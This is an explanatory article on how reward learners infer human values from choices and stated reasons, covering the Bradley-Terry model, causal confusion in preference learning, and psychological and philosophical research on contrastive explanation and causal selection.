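# Which cause a person names when explaining a choice, and how reward learners should model it

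## Background: learning what people value from choices and reasons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person values from what the person does or says. The evidence may be a choice between two options, a rating, a demonstration or an instruction. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives every option a number, higher for options the person likes better. Engineers use reward learning because a reward function written by hand tends to leave out something that matters in a situation nobody foresaw. Household robots can learn this way, and developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers.

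Some researchers now collect people's reasons along with their choices. People usually name only one or two of the many factors that played a part in a choice. Psychologists and philosophers call this singling out of one cause among several "causal selection", and they have studied which factors people name. A reward learner, meaning any system that infers a reward function from choices and reasons, has to assume something about how people select causes before it can use the reasons they give.

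### Features, weights and choice probabilities

Most reward learners describe an option by its features, which are measurable properties. When a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, as in the simulations that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, ran, the features include the arm's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person and how upright the cup stays. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much the person values it, and the reward is the weighted sum:

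R(option) = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + wₖ × fₖ

Only the differences between A and B matter when comparing them. Each feature's contribution is A's value on that feature minus B's, multiplied by the feature's weight. Some papers call this the component-wise advantage. The contributions add up to R(A) − R(B), so a positive contribution favours A and a negative one favours B.

People do not always take the option with the higher reward, least of all when the two are close. Reward learners usually allow for this with the Bradley-Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952:

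P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 0.3 gives about 0.57, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Many versions multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient, β, which is large for a person who rarely chooses the lower-reward option. When the reward is a weighted sum, doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights, so the examples below set β to 1.

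Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that the same pair of assumptions is standard in training language models. There the features are the coordinates of a text inside a neural network, rather than things like distance from a laptop. The network they used has 4,096 of these coordinates.

Both assumptions are simplifications. The Bradley-Terry rule in its usual form assumes that a person weighs every feature, but people attend to a few and neglect the rest. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own attention coefficient, which they set to zero if they assume the person ignored that feature in a given comparison.

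### Why choices alone are ambiguous

Suppose someone wants a robot to fetch a box big enough to hold toys. In every comparison, the robot's trainers show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person prefers the large red one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* to show that choices alone may not reveal a person's reason. The large box is always red, so the person might be choosing it for its size or its colour.

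Suppose large is scored as 1 and small as 0, and red as 1 and blue as 0. The difference in reward between a large red box and a small blue one is then the size weight plus the colour weight, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on that sum. Size and colour weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3 all predict the observed choice with probability 0.88. Another thousand comparisons of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of the sum but would not show how it divides between size and colour. If the choice is instead between a large blue box and a small red one, the first pair of weights gives the large box a probability of 0.88, the second gives it 0.12, and the third makes it nearly certain.

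Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. A reward model trained only on choices ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, and 54% when the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, the figures were 83% and 17%. The 17% is far below chance because the model had largely learned to prefer red.

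A large dataset does not solve this problem by itself. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models predicted unseen choices with 93% to 98% accuracy, but robots that optimised the learned rewards did badly. A robot meant to scratch an itch succeeded in about 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. Another, meant to feed a patient, learned to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction had always gone with a better result.

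*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), however, restates a theorem that choices following the Bradley-Terry rule do determine the best behaviour, provided that the person sees everything relevant and the learner has the choice probabilities for all possible comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that some ambiguity in the reward function can remain even with unlimited data. Not all of that ambiguity affects what the system should do. The problem in the box example comes from which pairs were offered. In the analysis in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each comparison by a noise-free chooser adds a single linear constraint on the weights, so further comparisons that give the same constraint add no information.

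If the trainers have thought of colour, they could just show a large blue box next to a small red one. Such a comparison is much harder to arrange when options differ in thousands of ways at once, most of which have no name. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would suppose that small classes had something to do with the choice and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not, but the Bradley-Terry rule does not favour either explanation.

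### What a reason adds

An easier remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways a car might drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the difference. Larger data sets have followed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a data set of people's choices between chatbot answers, in which annotators explained 44% of their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people tag 350 comparisons of robot routes with reasons such as "shorter path" or "safe clearance".

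The natural way to combine a reason with a choice is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of weights. It then multiplies each probability by how likely those weights make the evidence, and rescales so that the total is 1. With a choice and a reason there are two pieces of evidence:

posterior(weights) ∝ prior(weights) × P(choice | weights) × P(named reason | weights, situation)

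The Bradley-Terry rule gives the middle factor. The last factor is the selection model, which is the learner's assumption about how likely the person is to name each feature, given the person's values and the options. Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the named feature as independent once the weights are fixed, so someone who clicks on the wrong car can still name the right feature. They call this a design choice and mention an alternative in which the probability of a reason also depends on which option the person picked. In that version, "situation" has to include the choice.

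The boxes show how much hangs on the last factor. Let there be two hypotheses, "only size matters" and "only colour matters", each with prior probability 0.5 and each predicting the choice equally well. After the choice they stand where they were. The person now says "because it's bigger". If people name the property that matters nine times out of ten, and the other one the tenth time, the probability that size matters rises to 0.9. But suppose that people talk about size 95% of the time when size matters and 60% of the time when colour does, because colour seems a silly thing to bring up about a toy box. Then the same words raise the probability only to 0.61. And if they would mention size equally often in both cases, the reason is worth nothing. (The percentages are invented for the illustration.)

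Experiments so far mostly show that a correct reason helps. In the cube test, Hwang and colleagues trained one model on two tasks, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other. On the picking task with swapped colours, choices alone gave 60% accuracy, and their method of using reasons gave 82%. A simpler method with the same reasons reached 62%, so how a system uses the reason also matters. However, a program attached a stock sentence saying that the cube was larger to every comparison, so nobody had to decide what to mention.

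Some systems leave their selection model implicit. The network that Nayak and colleagues trained predicts the tags from the preferred route alone, without the rejected one as input, and any selection rule it has learned is contained in its parameters. Researchers who do state a rule commonly assume that the probability of naming a feature grows exponentially with its contribution. If people select reasons in some other way, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that even a small error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, badly distort the inferred reward.

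### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Reasons are one of many kinds of evidence about what people value. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a general way to interpret such evidence, treating all feedback as an approximately rational choice. This requires the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding" that maps each option to robot behaviour, so that the reward function can score it. The probability of an option then grows exponentially with the reward of the corresponding behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options.

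For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching it off stands for the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it on stands for whatever the robot was about to do, so the learner can conclude that the person prefers the first to the second. Similarly, the instruction "Do not go into the water" is literally consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. A learner that considers the other things the person could have said will infer that the person wanted something else. To combine several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, assuming the signals are independent given the reward. The scheme is still in wide use. Larian and colleagues apply it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six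 kinds of feedback, including descriptions of which features are good or bad.

A named reason only partly fits the recipe. It is a choice from a set, the factors the person could have mentioned, but the learner has to guess that set unless the person picks from a given list. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. The bigger difficulty is that it is unclear what the person maximises by giving one reason rather than another. Someone who has already picked the large red box gets the same box whether they say "it's big" or "it's red". The learner could treat the reason as an instruction ("bring me big boxes") and score that, but the person was explaining one past choice and may not have meant anything so general. Which reason the person gives must therefore depend on something besides the reward function.

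### Selecting a cause is different from finding the causes

When lightning strikes a dead tree and a forest burns, people say that the lightning caused the fire, even though the fire also needed oxygen. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, use this case to separate three tasks. The first is learning how the world works, for instance that fires need oxygen. The second is sorting the factors that had some influence on this fire (lightning, oxygen, dry wood) from those that had none, such as the colour of the trees. The third is causal selection, in which a person who already knows everything relevant still treats one factor as more of a cause than another. The degree to which the person treats a factor as a cause is that factor's causal strength.

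Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, makes the same distinction between causal relevance and selection. A lit match and dry leaves are both relevant to a fire, but people pick the match as the cause. Many philosophers long thought that such selection depended on passing interests and followed no system, and David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward replies that experiments have since found regular patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists selection as a separate question from whether two events are causally connected and which of them is the cause.

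In the psychologists' experiments, participants know the causes, and researchers ask which one they will single out. A reward learner has the reverse problem, because it hears which cause the person singled out and must infer the causes, that is, the weights. A model of selection that predicts the named reason from the causes supplies the last factor in the Bayesian formula.

### Two flats

Someone looking for a place to live chooses flat A over flat B. Flat A has a short commute and is quiet. Flat B has a long commute and is noisy, but it is cheaper.

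| Feature | Flat A | Flat B | Contribution to choosing A | How common in this city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | short | long | +2 | 90% of flats have a short commute |
| Noise | quiet | noisy | +1.5 | 10% of flats are quiet |
| Rent | higher | lower | −3.2 | – |
| Total | | | +0.3 | |

The total is barely positive, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives A a probability of about 0.57. It is simpler to work out what caused the choice if we ignore the noise in people's decisions and assume the person takes whichever flat has the higher total. Flat A then needed both advantages to be chosen. Without the quiet the total would have been −1.2, and without the short commute it would have been −1.7, so in either case the person would have taken flat B.

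Asked why they chose A, the person says: "because it's quiet."

The learner has only the two flats, the choice, the city and the three words, and must infer the contributions listed in the table. It could infer that this person cares more about quiet than about a short commute, which would be false, or only that quiet counts for something. The answer might also carry information about the commute and the rent, which the person did not mention.

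## Contrast: a reason answers "why this rather than that?"

If someone chooses flat A, which is quiet, over flat B, which is noisy, "because it's quiet" is a sensible explanation. If B were quiet too, the explanation would be odd, even from someone who values quiet above everything else. Writers on explanation call what happened the "fact" and the alternative they compare it with the "foil". In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the foil.

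### Choosing a comparison

One event can have several foils, and each may call for a different cause. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) retells a story the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used to illustrate this. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, which the location of the money doesn't explain, because it is the same for people who never rob anyone.

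Bas van Fraassen gave such questions the general form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" P is the fact, and X is the "contrast class", the set of possibilities under consideration. Anyone who asks the question assumes that P is true and everything else in X is false. The answer, "because A", must be true and relevant to P. Van Fraassen treated relevance as a separate relation, so the contrast class alone does not determine which true statements count as answers.

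Germund Hesslow thought that the contrast could settle this. Many conditions contribute to a barn fire, including a dropped cigarette, dry hay, oxygen and the lack of sprinklers, yet most people are satisfied with the cigarette. Hesslow's explanation is that we are comparing this barn with other barns, which also contain oxygen and dry hay and mostly have no sprinklers. A cause explains the difference if it passes two tests:

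- If the cause had been present in the comparison barns, they would have burned too.
- If the cause had been absent from this barn, it would not have burned.

Oxygen passes the second test but fails the first, since the other barns also have oxygen and did not burn. The cigarette passes both. If we instead compare the barn with one where somebody also dropped a cigarette but the hay was too damp to catch fire, the cigarette fails the first test and the dry hay passes both. The choice of comparison therefore determines which cause we select. When nobody specifies a comparison, people tend to use the normal case, which favours unusual factors.

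The same tests apply to the two flats. The person would not have chosen flat A if it had lacked either its quiet or its short commute, so both features pass the second test. They also pass the first, because the person would have taken B if it had shared either advantage. The rent fails, because a higher rent would not have made B more attractive. The contrast with B rules out the rent and leaves two features that the person could reasonably name.

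### The difference condition

David Lewis suggested a slightly different rule, under which we explain why P happened rather than Q by naming something in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q. He explained why he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford by saying that Monash University had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he preferred Melbourne.

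Peter Lipton's "difference condition" avoids this problem by requiring an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the actual history of not-Q. An invitation from Oxford would correspond to the one from Monash, so if both universities had invited Lewis, Monash's invitation would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. Likewise, saying that a flat is quiet does not explain choosing it over another quiet flat.

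Dennis Temple objected that contrast adds nothing new, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about the two facts combined. Lipton replied that the combined question is much harder to answer than the contrastive one, because a full answer has to explain both P and the failure of Q. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. If you know only that the animal in the picture has four wings, you can explain why the program classed it as a bee rather than a fly, since flies have two. To give the whole cause of the answer "bee", you would also need to know about its legs, eyes and sting. Lipton's reply seems right for everyday choices too, where people give reasons without going through every pro and con. Such reasons are easy to give, but a reward learner gets very little information from them about the other features.

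So far the foil has been something that could not have happened together with the fact, as when a person rents one flat and not the other. Lipton noticed that people also contrast compatible facts, such as one leaf being blue and another yellow. Petri Ylikoski treats these contrasts as a separate kind of question, in which both events happened, in two different processes. For instance, one could ask why somebody took a quiet flat this year but a noisy one last year. The answer might be a change in the person rather than the flats, such as working nights or earning more. A reward learner that assumes fixed weights would misread this answer, because the answer explains why the weights or the budget changed.

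### Causes as pairs of events

Miller formalized the difference condition using structural causal models, which are systems of equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. He defines a contrastive cause as a pair of events in which the same variables take different values. The actual values must be part of a cause of the fact, and the alternative values must be part of a cause of the foil in some situation that the model allows but that did not occur. The two sets must have no value in common, and the pair should cover as many variables as these conditions permit.

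In the arthropod program, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes. Bees have a sting and four wings, while flies have no sting and two wings. The six legs are a cause of the answer "bee", since a different number would have changed it, but the contrast with a fly includes only the sting and the number of wings. Miller proved that replacing all the differing values with those of the foil makes the foil true, so a picture with no sting and two wings would have produced the answer "fly". The definition does not determine whether a person would mention the sting or the wings.

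The flat hunter now compares A with a third flat, C, which is as quiet as A and costs the same but is as far from work as B. The person's weights have not changed.

| Feature | Contribution to choosing A over B | Contribution to choosing A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | +2 | +2 |
| Noise | +1.5 | 0 |
| Rent | −3.2 | 0 |
| Total | +0.3 | +2 |

"Because it's quiet" was a fair answer when the foil was B. When the foil is C, the apt answer is "because it's close to work". The person values quiet as much as before, but the two flats are equally quiet.

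People don't name a feature that is the same across all the options, however much it matters to them. Someone with asthma might refuse any flat with mould, but they won't mention mould if none of the flats on offer has it. The learner can't infer the weight they put on mould from their choices either, because a tied feature adds nothing to the difference in reward. To learn that weight, it has to show the person two flats that differ in mould.

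### What people cite when they compare options

Psychologists have studied a related pattern in how people justify their choices. In *Comparison and Choice*, Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) distinguish two kinds of difference between options. An "alignable" difference is between values on a dimension that both options share, such as the prizes of two lotteries. A "nonalignable" difference is a property on a dimension that only one option has.

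Markman and Medin (1995), in *Similarity and Alignment in Choice*, asked people to justify their choices between video games, and found that the justifications contained more alignable than nonalignable differences. Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, tested whether this would hold even when the nonalignable properties were important. They wrote paired descriptions of invented colleges. On two topics, such as housing, both descriptions gave information, one favourable and the other neutral, which made the difference alignable. On two others, such as the quality of teaching, only one description gave information, which made the difference nonalignable. They deleted different sentences for different participants, so that every sentence was used in both kinds of difference.

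Participants imagined helping a younger sibling decide where to apply, and chose one college from each of four pairs. Thirty-two of them typed a justification after each choice, citing an average of 2.94 alignable properties and 1.81 nonalignable ones, out of a possible eight of each. Another 24 thought aloud while choosing, and mentioned an average of 5.96 alignable properties and 3.66 nonalignable ones.

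Importance made little difference. In the written answers, people cited the less important alignable properties more often than the more important nonalignable ones, by 1.22 to 0.91. Among those who thought aloud, the gap was wider, at 2.92 to 1.58. A learner that takes a named reason as a sign of a large weight could therefore overestimate that weight. However, other students supplied the importance ratings, so a property may have mattered more or less to the person choosing than its rating indicates. The "less important" topics also averaged between 2.73 and 3.60 on a five-point scale, so they were still moderately important.

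It may seem strange that people neglected properties that only one college had, since these look like ideal contrasts. But the descriptions did not state that the other college had poor teaching. They left teaching out, so readers could not tell whether the colleges differed. People may also find an isolated fact hard to judge. In a separate rating task, readers who saw a favourable and a neutral statement about the same topic together rated them 2.22 points apart on a seven-point scale. For readers who saw only one of the two, the gap was 1.11. (These figures come from an analysis that Lindemann and Markman added after seeing the data.)

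The thinking-aloud results suggest that people neglected nonalignable information while choosing, not just when explaining their choices. If so, their reasons may have accurately reflected how they chose but still been a poor guide to what they would value with fuller information.

People can also match up the parts of two options differently from how an engineer would. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with two lotteries, in which the colour of a marble determined the prize. One lottery was at least as good as the other for every colour, and everybody chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then recoloured some marbles without changing any of the probabilities or prizes. Now a green marble lost $10 in the better lottery and won $30 in the worse one, and 58% of another group chose the worse one, apparently because they compared green with green. The two versions would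 have been identical to a learner whose features were the probabilities of each prize.

### When the learner has to guess the foil

In a pairwise comparison the foil is clear, because the learner showed the person both options. With a demonstration, the learner has to infer the foil. Someone who guides a robot arm around the edge of a table might be contrasting that path with a straight line, the robot's last attempt or some other route. Single ratings have the same problem. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues imagine an electronic assistant that asks whether you liked a film. You say yes, and add that you really like John Hurt. You might be comparing the film with others that lack John Hurt, or explaining why you enjoyed it despite a weak script.

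A learner that does not know the foil can average over the possibilities:

P(named reason | weights, fact) = Σ P(foil | weights, fact) × P(named reason | weights, fact, foil)

Suppose the learner knows that the person took flat A, and considers B and C equally likely as the foil. Suppose also that someone comparing A with B mentions the quiet half the time and the commute the other half, while someone comparing it with C can only mention the commute. If the person says "because it's quiet", the foil must have been B. If they say "because it's close to work", the probability of B falls from one half to one third. A learner that had simply assumed B might conclude that the person cares more about the commute than about noise, when the likelier explanation is that the flats tied on noise. (The probabilities are made up, but the effect does not depend on the exact figures.)

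The first probability in the formula is hard to estimate. Lipton remarked that facts and foils tend to be closely related, and Miller gives the example that people are more likely to ask "why a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why a crow rather than an emu?" If the same is true of choices, a close runner-up is a likely foil. But which option came second depends on the weights, so the learner has to infer the foil and the weights together. Jeon and colleagues' warning about guessing the wrong set of options applies here too.

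### Learning from features that tell two cases apart

In "discriminative feature feedback", a protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed, the learner supplies the foil. This learner classifies things rather than estimating a reward. Shown a seahorse, it might answer "mammal" and point to a horse, an earlier example that it treats as similar. The teacher corrects the label to "fish" and names a feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water". The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, so it is acceptable even though whales also live in water.

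Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The learner keeps a list of rules, each based on an earlier example. When a new case fits a rule but has a different label, the learner adds a condition to that rule, such as "does not live in water". When a case fits no rule and the default guess is wrong, the learner starts a new rule with the teacher's feature as its first condition.

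They proved that this method makes at most m² mistakes. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list. The list never has more than one rule per group, so it has at most m rules. A rule starts with one condition, and each condition added later excludes at least one whole group that the rule had wrongly covered, so no rule has more than m conditions. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether there are 20 possible features or infinitely many. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is k × m. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) later proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on the order of m² in the worst case.

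In a small test with 101 animals, seven classes and 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. The researchers picked a feature at random from those that distinguished the two animals, rather than asking a human teacher to choose one.

The random picks were good enough because the method needs no assumption about which discriminating feature a teacher will choose. It learns only where a feature makes a difference, not how much the feature matters compared with others. A reward learner needs those weights to predict choices between competing advantages, as when commute and quiet compete with rent, so it cannot use this method to avoid the question of which feature a person will name.

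Even for classification, the teacher's feature has to be general enough. If the teacher had said that the seahorse, unlike the horse, is small, this would be true of the two animals, but the learner would then exclude small animals such as mice from a rule meant to cover land mammals. Dasgupta and Sabato therefore allow for some exceptions, where the teacher's label or feature does not fit the groups. With m groups and up to k exceptions, of which at most s lead the teacher to give the same misleading feature about the same group, their algorithm makes no more than (m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) mistakes. For ten groups, the limit is 110 mistakes with no exceptions. With five exceptions, it is 375 if no two produce the same misleading feature about the same group, and 510 if two do.

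Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups and allowed any set of possible teachers. In one problem they constructed, a learner with this kind of feedback makes at most one mistake, while a learner that receives only labels has no finite limit on its mistakes. Teacher errors can greatly reduce this advantage. In ordinary online learning, if there is a finite limit on mistakes with perfect feedback, then even when the feedback contains errors, some algorithm will do nearly as well, on average and in the long run, as the best available rule. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that discriminative feedback offers no such general guarantee, although suitable algorithms exist for some sets of teachers.

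## Abnormality: why the unusual factor gets named

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who studied how courts decide what caused an injury, argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people attribute a forest fire to lightning rather than oxygen because lightning is abnormal. Forests always contain oxygen, so its presence is only a condition of the fire. What counts as abnormal depends on the place. In a factory that keeps oxygen away from its machines, an oxygen leak would be abnormal, and people would probably name it as the cause of a fire.

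Oxygen is an extreme case, because it is always there. Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick found in 1991, as Woodward notes, that people don't judge a constant factor to be a cause at all. But rarity also matters when both factors vary. People name the lightning as the cause of a fire rather than the dry leaves, even though leaves are sometimes wet. The two flats resemble this case, since short commutes are common in the city and quiet is rare. If people explain choices the way they explain fires, the person will mention the quiet even if the commute matters more to them.

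### Rare, forbidden or faulty

"Abnormal" can mean several things. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, distinguish statistical norms, which concern how often something happens, from prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws and institutional policies. Machines and organs also have norms of proper functioning, which a loose wire or an irregular heartbeat violates without any wrongdoing. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people combine all these norms into a single sense of how normal something is. Each kind of norm is a rough guide to the others because people often do what they think best, and an option that many people choose is seldom terrible.

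A common event can therefore still be abnormal. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) showed this with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, despite the receptionist's reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Both acts were common and equally necessary for the problem, but only the professor's broke a rule. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem."

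Rules also affect which omissions people treat as causes. In another of Knobe's experiments, a factory machine broke down because nobody had oiled it. Oiling it was Lauren's job, not Jane's, though either could have prevented the breakdown. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown 3.34 on average, and the same claim about Jane 0.37.

### Explaining what people do

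Psychologists applied a similar idea to human behaviour in the 1980s. In 1967 Harold Kelley had proposed that people explain a behaviour by looking for whatever is present when it occurs and absent when it does not. To explain why John laughed at a comedian, they would ask whether other people laughed too, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he has laughed at this one before. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) noted that people's answers differed systematically from what such models predicted, and proposed that people look for an abnormal condition instead. If nobody else laughed, John is the unusual factor. If John laughs at no other comedian, the comedian is unusual, and if he has never laughed at this one before, something about that evening is. Two experiments in the paper supported this "abnormal conditions focus model". *Attribution in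 conversational context* reports later experiments that also favour the abnormal condition over Kelley's criterion.

In one example, Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone he knows, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. Participants in several experiments, including Hilton and Slugoski's, mostly attributed his help to the occasion. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, adds that we would probably still think of Paul as helpful. What explains this act therefore differs from what Paul is generally like. This difference is especially relevant to learning what people value, because a weight in a reward function resembles the general trait, while a named reason explains the act.

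The format of the question also affected the answers. In two studies that offered combinations such as "something about Paul together with Linda" among the possible answers, 61% and 48% of responses were combinations, compared with 35% and 37% in two studies without the full list. A reward learner that lets people tick only one feature may therefore miss that they had two in mind.

### How one factor's abnormality weakens another

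In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) asked why one person's negligence should change what another person caused.

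They propose that people care whether a cause would still have been enough if circumstances had been slightly different. The sale led to an injury only because the adults were careless. Their carelessness makes it easy to imagine them being careful, in which case the sale would have done no harm, so the sale seems a weaker cause. If this is right, the effect should disappear when the second factor would have been enough by itself.

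In each of four experiments, Kominsky and colleagues kept one factor the same and made another either normal or abnormal. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the unchanged factor caused the outcome.

| Unchanged factor | Other factor | Needed for the outcome | Rating when the other factor was normal | Rating when it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue buys one of a pair of bookends | Bill buys or steals the other | both | 4.40 | 3.37 |
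| Suzy logs in to a computer | Billy logs in, with or without permission | both | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Suzy enters an office | Billy enters, with or without permission | both | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy enters an office | Billy enters, with or without permission | either | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Alex's coin lands heads | Alex makes a likely or unlikely dice roll | both | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Alex's coin lands heads | Alex makes a likely or unlikely dice roll | either | 4.27 | 4.46 |

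The bookend result has another possible explanation. Participants thought it was worse for the couple to own the pair if Bill had stolen his half, so they may have wanted to clear Sue of blame. The researchers therefore varied the outcome as well in the computer story. When Billy and Suzy logged in at the same moment, the computer deleted either important customer information or e-mails containing dangerous viruses. Suzy's rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90 even when the result was good and there was no blame to clear her of.

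The office had a motion detector that went off when two people came in or, in the other version, when one did. Billy's disobedience lowered Suzy's rating only when two people were needed. This is also evidence against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among the causes, since Billy's disobedience should then have lowered Suzy's rating in both versions. The dice game showed the same effect with a rare event instead of disobedience. To win, Alex needed both the right coin flip and a high enough total on two dice. Depending on the version, the total had to be more than 2, which happens 35 times in 36, or more than 11, which happens once in 36. People saw the coin flip as much less of a cause when the roll Alex needed was rare.

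### When either factor would have been enough

*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard that contradicts what researchers had assumed for decades, that people always favour abnormal causes. Participants watched clips in which two balls rolled towards a third. Each ball had to pass a blocker, and one blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one version, the third ball went through a gate only if both balls hit it, and in the other, one hit was enough. After ten clips, participants saw both balls get past their blockers and chose which "because" statement better described what had happened.

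When both hits were necessary, participants chose the ball that seldom got through, but when one was enough, they chose the ball that usually did. So people favour the abnormal factor in "conjunctive" arrangements, where the outcome needs both factors, and the normal factor in "disjunctive" ones, where either is enough. Researchers call these effects "abnormal inflation" and "abnormal deflation", respectively.

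The pattern has limits. Woodward discusses trials from the same experiment in which the third ball needed both hits but neither ball got through. People named each ball half the time, although one would expect them to name the ball that was usually blocked, since either blocked ball was enough to explain the failure. Normality also seems irrelevant when one cause forestalls another. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, people say that Suzy's rock broke it, and Woodward expects them to say so however often either of them throws rocks. He cites forthcoming experiments with simulated collisions in which the first cause got the highest possible rating and the forestalled one got zero, regardless of their frequencies.

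### Imagined alternatives or accountability?

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that norms affect causal judgments by influencing which alternatives people imagine. To judge whether an event made a difference, people imagine something else in its place and ask whether the outcome would have changed. They readily replace an abnormal event with a normal one but seldom do the reverse. People easily imagine Professor Smith leaving the pens alone, but hardly anyone imagines the assistant doing so, though it would have helped just as much.

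They support the first step with an older study by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants read about Mr Jones, who died on his way home when a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light. In one version, he had left work early to run errands and taken his usual route. In the other, he had taken a scenic route along the lake. Participants knew he sometimes did either of these things, and completed the sentence "if only…" as his family might have. Those who read that he left early tended to wish he had left at his regular time, and those who read about the scenic drive wished he had taken his regular route.

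Other psychologists suspect that participants in the pen experiment were really judging people. Mark Alicke argued in 1992 that the wish to blame someone distorts our view of what that person caused. Samland and Waldmann think the word "cause" is ambiguous. It can refer either to a mechanism or to a person's accountability, so a participant who blames the professor may be judging only accountability. Kirfel and colleagues also place Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood in this group, because the two connect causal judgements with how responsible an agent was.

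The main experiment supporting this view is in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*. Samland and Waldmann predicted that norms would stop affecting causal judgements if participants concentrated on the mechanism. They presented the causal information one trial at a time, as in a learning task, instead of only describing it in a story, and norms no longer influenced the judgements.

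Hitchcock and Knobe looked for cases where somebody or something violates a norm but there is nothing to blame anyone for. Their study had 3,422 participants, including 327 with philosophy professorships or doctorates. In one story, a patient could receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both signed for it. The pharmacist properly confirmed that the hospital had it in stock. The doctor approved it even though hospital policy forbade it because of dangerous side effects, and the patient recovered. Participants gave 3.9 out of 7 to the claim that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 to the same claim about the pharmacist's.

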